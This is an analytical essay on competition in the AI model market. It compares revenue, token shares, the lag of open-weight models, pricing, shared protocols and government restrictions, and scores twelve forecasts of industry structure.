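Counting releases gives the lowest figure because every model counts equally, however many people use it. If ten developers each released one model and one of them made 90 percent of the sales, the index would be 1,000 by releases and above 8,100 by sales. The release count helps show how many organizations can build a leading model, but it is a poor measure of who is winning customers.

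Counting by country gives a very high figure because it treats all of a country's developers as one supplier. That might suit a government worried about depending on China, but it doesn't work for predicting prices, because Chinese developers compete with each other. The 2026 figure is also unreliable because it comes from only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of a little over 4,000.

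### Revenue and tokens

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI went from having more than twice Anthropic's revenue to having much less. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's almost tripled, to about $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Some forecasters compare AI with cloud computing, but Amazon has led that market for well over a decade.

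OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion a year for OpenAI was about $20 billion too high because it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If the same proportion applies, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue on Anthropic's basis would be about $14 billion, closer to Anthropic's but still lower.

These two figures are enough to show that the market is probably highly concentrated by revenue. Even if all other sellers of access to AI models were too small to add anything to the HHI, together they would need to earn more than about $20 billion a quarter to bring it below 1,800, whichever figure for OpenAI is right. Google is the only other developer likely to sell models on a similar scale, and it does not publish its revenue from them.

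Usage data from the routing service OpenRouter suggest a much more open market. Taboga used the data to estimate the share of traffic going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | Four US labs' closed models (trillion) | Their share (percent) | Everyone else (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64 | 0.19 |
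| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62 | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23 | 44.81 |

The four labs kept their share of traffic for a year after DeepSeek released R1, then lost most of it in six months. Their traffic still nearly tripled in those six months, but everyone else's grew almost 16-fold.

OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, decided against using its data to study open models because its users and choice of models were limited and its figures were skewed towards models that people could not easily get elsewhere. A bank that uses only Claude probably buys it from Anthropic or a cloud company, so its usage would not appear in OpenRouter's data.

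By a rough calculation, OpenRouter accounts for perhaps 1 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025 in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens. At that price, the four labs' 13.19 trillion tokens would have brought in about $25 million in a week, while Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $2 billion a week in the third quarter. Subscriptions explain some of the difference, but the $25 million estimate would have to be far too low for OpenRouter's share to be large.

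Token share is also a poor guide to share of spending, because open models are much cheaper. In the mid-2025 study, closed models processed about 80 percent of tokens at $1.86 per million and open models processed the rest at $0.23, so closed models accounted for about 97 percent of spending. At the same prices, closed models' 23 percent of tokens in July 2026 would have accounted for about 71 percent of spending.

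The difference in developers' revenue is even larger. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, according to a press report that Taboga cites. That is about $75 million a quarter, and Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter was more than 200 times as much.

Downloads are a third measure, though they cover only open models. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17 percent of downloads and American developers had 16 percent. But the largest single source, with 16 percent, was a community that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary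 computers. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would change the market shares.

The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial suppliers of closed models and a much more crowded field of open ones, where users favour a few. The count of four is close to Amodei's "three, maybe four" players, but it covers only the closed part of the market.

### How far behind open-weight models are

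Forecasts that AI models will become commodities depend on free or cheap models staying close to the best ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 with a benchmark index from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
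|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

As of 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177. The lag has varied a lot since Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, with no clear trend.

Open models were further behind in 2023, when Sernau wrote that outsiders were catching up with Google and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis compared models on four tests, scoring the best result of each period as 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, and Llama 2, which Meta released three months after Sernau's memo, averaged 39.9. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

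The size of the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of capabilities, and has also published an average of three months. In October 2026 it found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers train their models on problems that resemble the public tests, so public scores overstate how well trailing models perform.

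All of these estimates count from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka points out that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The lag could grow if labs find a way to stop competitors from learning from their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Nobody has established how much this helped, and Taboga doubts that distillation can fully reproduce a model trained by reinforcement learning. A model that only imitates another's answers doesn't get the practice in recovering from its own mistakes that reinforcement learning provides.

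If distillation is important, AI companies can follow the leaders at low cost partly because they can use the leaders' own products. This was not true of railroads or cloud computing.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices around two releases by Chinese developers reflected how investors expected open-weight models to affect the industry. Taboga compared prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

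| Change in price (percent) | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1 |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1 |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies bore the losses. In January 2025 investors sold shares in chipmakers because DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost, and they concluded that the industry would need fewer chips. They were wrong, because cheaper models led people to use them far more. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025, and a year later its quarterly revenue had reached $82 billion.

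In July 2026 share prices fell most at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that also publish open-weight models. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models but have other large businesses, and their share prices changed little. Taboga concludes that a strong new model mostly threatens companies that sell similar models and little else.

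This evidence is only suggestive, because both periods fell in earnings season and the second overlapped with a wider sell-off in chip stocks and an escalation of the US–Iran war. Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused the price changes. Zhipu's 35 percent fall is hard to explain by general market news, but the smaller changes could easily have other causes.

DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in maths and science, but OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1-preview, at $15 per million input tokens against $0.55 for R1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, and running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost 54 percent more with Opus ($3,753) than with Kimi ($2,437). The premium for a closed model shrank mainly because Moonshot charged much more than DeepSeek had.

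Three months later Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and Opus scored 58. Some customers are evidently willing to pay twice as much for a slightly better model, which counts against pure Bertrand competition at the top of the market.

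Prices in the lower tiers have fallen steeply. Du estimates that the price of models in the cheapest tier halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.5 years, while flagship prices show almost no trend. But Du defines the flagship tier as models costing more than $5 per million input tokens. A model that becomes cheaper than that leaves the tier, which limits how far prices within it can fall.

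Du's figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more helpful. In the third quarter of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview cost 83 times as much as the average model without this ability. DeepSeek's R1 then cost about half the average, but in the following quarter OpenAI's o3 cost 23 times the average. Each comparison depends on a single reasoning model, so the numbers are rough. They show a developer regaining high prices by offering something new, a pattern that the comparisons with railroads and electricity leave out.

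Kimi K3's release also showed why a good model is not enough to win the market. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. In the same period, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index. Still, some firms switch models when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

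### Meta and open models

Zuckerberg's comparison of AI with Linux depended on Meta, or someone else, continuing to publish leading models. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model available only in its own apps and to a few selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this more restrictive than rivals' paid models, though Meta said it hoped to publish later versions.

In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a version of Muse Spark that anyone can download. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on two high-end Mac computers. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many, but not all, developers use the model for free.

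Three days earlier, Meta had introduced a more capable model, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as the company's best. Meta has returned to releasing open models, but it sells access to this one without publishing the weights. It was the leading American developer of open-weight models until 1 December, when Amazon released Ergo.

OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have also published open-weight models, but OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed. Taboga says that offering both open and closed products is one of the ways closed software vendors adapted to open source. Linux is different because any company can use and sell it without a competitor's permission, and its developers don't keep a more advanced closed edition.

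### Shared protocols

Developers have agreed on common interfaces much more readily than forecasts of industry structure would suggest. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, Google in April and Microsoft in May. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation, which Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

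| Months after first public release | Kubernetes (June 2014) | MCP (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| A leading rival adopts it | 40 (Docker) | 4 (OpenAI) |
| Another large supplier adopts it | 41 (Amazon offers a managed service) | 5 (Google) |
| The creator announces its transfer to a foundation | 13 | 12 |

Google and Anthropic took about the same time to give up control, but Anthropic's rivals did not wait for the transfer as Google's had. The neutral foundation therefore can't have persuaded OpenAI to adopt MCP.

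Ease of adoption is a more likely explanation. Supporting MCP means adding a way for a model to call outside tools, while supporting Kubernetes meant changing how a company ran its data centres. Docker also had its own orchestrator to protect. OpenAI had tried a similar idea with ChatGPT plugins, but shut them down in 2024. All model developers gain when their models can reach more tools, so MCP meets the three conditions that helped HTML and Kubernetes.

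Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, has made less progress with other model developers. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, with Amazon and Microsoft among the founding members, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A that summer. A company that wants customers to use only its own agents has less to gain from a protocol that connects them to its rivals' agents. The incentives are a little like those in messaging apps, although business customers can demand compatibility, which WhatsApp's users never did.

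The third common interface is the format in which programs send requests to a model. Most of the industry copied OpenAI's format without formally agreeing on a standard. When Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro, he used a command written for any service that accepts OpenAI's format and had to supply only an address, a key and the name of the model. Several Chinese developers also accept requests in Anthropic's format, so people can run Anthropic's coding tool on a competitor's model.

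OpenAI's format became a standard even though it has no neutral owner and so doesn't meet all three conditions. Copying it takes almost no work, and a small developer gains a lot from being easy to try. OpenAI can still change the format at any time, leaving everyone else to decide whether to follow.

As with SQL, a shared format doesn't necessarily make it easy to leave a supplier. Taboga lists what customers still have to move, including chat histories, tests written for one model's behavior, and connections to company systems. The list includes MCP connections, because a company has to set up passwords and access rules for each one even though the protocol is standard.

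So far, though, switching between AI models seems far easier than switching between clouds. The cloud market has had nothing like the sudden change in shares on OpenRouter, although OpenRouter's customers may switch more readily than most.

### Governments and model releases

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could remove a leading AI company's best products from the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes what happened. An executive order that month asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.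 Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare calls this a licensing system in practice, which seems fair, because a developer that knows its product can disappear for 19 days has a strong reason to ask permission first. The comparisons with databases, cloud computing and containers include nothing similar. The closest precedent is the antitrust case over browsers, which took years.

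This could make the industry more or less concentrated. Approval takes staff and time, which large companies can spare more easily, so a licensing system may reduce the number of developers at the frontier. But customers who lost access to their main model in June also have good reason to keep a second supplier, or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Grogan had made this second argument to governments three months earlier.

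Other governments have restricted Chinese models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted similar rules for its state administration that July. In the US, a bill to bar Chinese models from federal agencies had not passed by August 2026. These measures apply only to public bodies, so Chinese developers have kept most of their potential customers. A ban on private use would make the Western model market much more concentrated, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

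China's government supports its developers by investing in computing and providing vouchers that reduce what firms pay for it. This helps explain how so many companies can sell models at low prices. Public money is also one way that firms selling at cost could keep paying for training.

Nadella predicted in February 2025 that governments would not leave private companies alone with a technology this powerful, and so far he has been right. Kshirsagar's point that no regulator limits what AI companies can charge still holds, because the American controls affect which models companies can sell, not their prices.

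### Forecasts with dates

Very few people have made dated forecasts of AI market share that anyone could score. People regularly bet on prediction markets such as Polymarket about which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month, but these rankings don't measure market share. OpenAI's models stayed near the top of the rankings while Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue.

One forecast about open models came due on 3 December 2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones and predicted that they would catch up that day. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, a company that helps businesses run AI models, and would benefit if open models did well.

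Raschka's count, published that day, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Dborin's prediction was closer to coming true in late October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models in November. Dborin gave no probability, but someone who had put 90 percent on the prediction would have a Brier score of 0.81.

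Extending a trend worked relatively well in the studies of older technology forecasts. This forecast treated the lag as shrinking steadily, but the lag depends on when two groups of companies each choose to release their models.

### The comparisons so far

The table rates the scorable versions of the twelve forecasts. "Contradicted so far" means the claim would fail if its deadline were today. "Too early" means either that nobody has published the necessary data or that the forecaster expected the outcome only after some change that hasn't happened yet, such as the end of the boom in training spending. A claim with several parts counts as correct only if every part is true.

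| Forecast and past case | Claim | Judged at the end of | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau: Stable Diffusion | Closed models take less than half of model revenue | 2026 | Contradicted so far | Anthropic and OpenAI took about $27 billion in one quarter, and Moonshot was earning about $75 million |
| Grogan: electric utilities and railroads | No developer takes more than half of revenue, and gross margins are below 20 percent | 2026 | Contradicted so far | The first part is probably true, but Anthropic's accounts imply a much higher margin |
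| Zuckerberg: Linux | One open-weight family processes more than half of all tokens | 2028 | Contradicted so far | No developer has a fifth of the tokens even on OpenRouter, which favours open models |
| Nadella, February 2025: Oracle, IBM and Windows | No developer takes more than half of business spending, and open-weight models take at least 10 percent | 2028 | Too early | Nobody publishes either share, and Anthropic may be close to half |
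| Nadella, November 2025: databases | Closed models cost at most 25 percent more than equally good open ones | 2028 | Contradicted so far | Claude Opus 4.8 cost 54 percent more to test than Kimi K3 |
| Taboga: open-source software | Closed models earn more than in 2026, and open ones process a third of tokens | 2028 | Too early | The forecast is two months old and 2026 is not over |
| Fideres: digital platforms | Two chatbots have more than 80 percent of consumer use | 2028 | Too early | The top three have about 91 percent, so the top two could have anything from 61 to 91 |
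| Natural monopoly: railroads and social media | One developer takes more than 70 percent of revenue | 2030 | Contradicted so far | Anthropic has at most 63 percent even if OpenAI is its only rival |
| Amodei: cloud computing | Three or four developers take 80 percent of revenue, none takes half, and each makes an operating profit | 2030 | Too early | Revenue is concentrated, but Anthropic and OpenAI both lost money in the third quarter |
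| Narayanan and Kapur: six capital-heavy industries | The three largest labs earn gross margins below 20 percent on access and get most revenue from products | 2030 | Too early | Margins are high now, but computing capacity is still scarce |
| Kshirsagar: railroads, electricity and telecoms, as a contrast | Cloud companies and their partner labs take more than half of spending on AI applications | 2030 | Too early | There is no reliable total for application spending |
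| *Model-Native Computing Architecture*: personal computers | The five largest developers support one protocol, and big technology firms work in fewer than three layers | 2030 | Contradicted so far | MCP has wide support, but the big firms work in three to four layers |

None of the twelve counts as supported, partly because most of them make more than one claim. Nadella, Amodei, Grogan, and Narayanan and Kapur would all be doing well if they had predicted only that several developers would share the market. Forecasts of price and profit have done worse, at least while computing power has been scarce.

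The verdict on Grogan depends on gross margins, which have to be inferred. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3 percent of its revenue, after an operating profit in the second. If its gross margin after running its models had been only 20 percent, or $3.4 billion, all of its research, training, sales and administration would have had to cost about $4 billion, which is very little for a company training frontier models. Dylan Patel's figure of more than 60 percent for 2025 would leave about $10.8 billion for those costs, which is more believable.

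OpenAI's position is worse, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, more than its revenue, according to The Next Web. This is the strongest evidence against Amodei's comparison with cloud computing, because AWS already had a good margin when Amazon first published the division's results. Amodei's explanation, that the labs are paying for much larger future models, may be right, but nobody can test it until a lab stops increasing its spending.

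Nadella's forecast about business customers is at more risk than it looks. Much of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. If half of OpenAI's $14 billion in quarterly revenue comes from business customers and nearly all of Anthropic's $17 billion does, all other sellers combined would need about $10 billion a quarter from businesses to keep Anthropic below half. Microsoft and Google may sell that much, but neither reports the figure. Corporate buyers haven't accepted a single supplier so far, but they seem to be moving towards a favourite.
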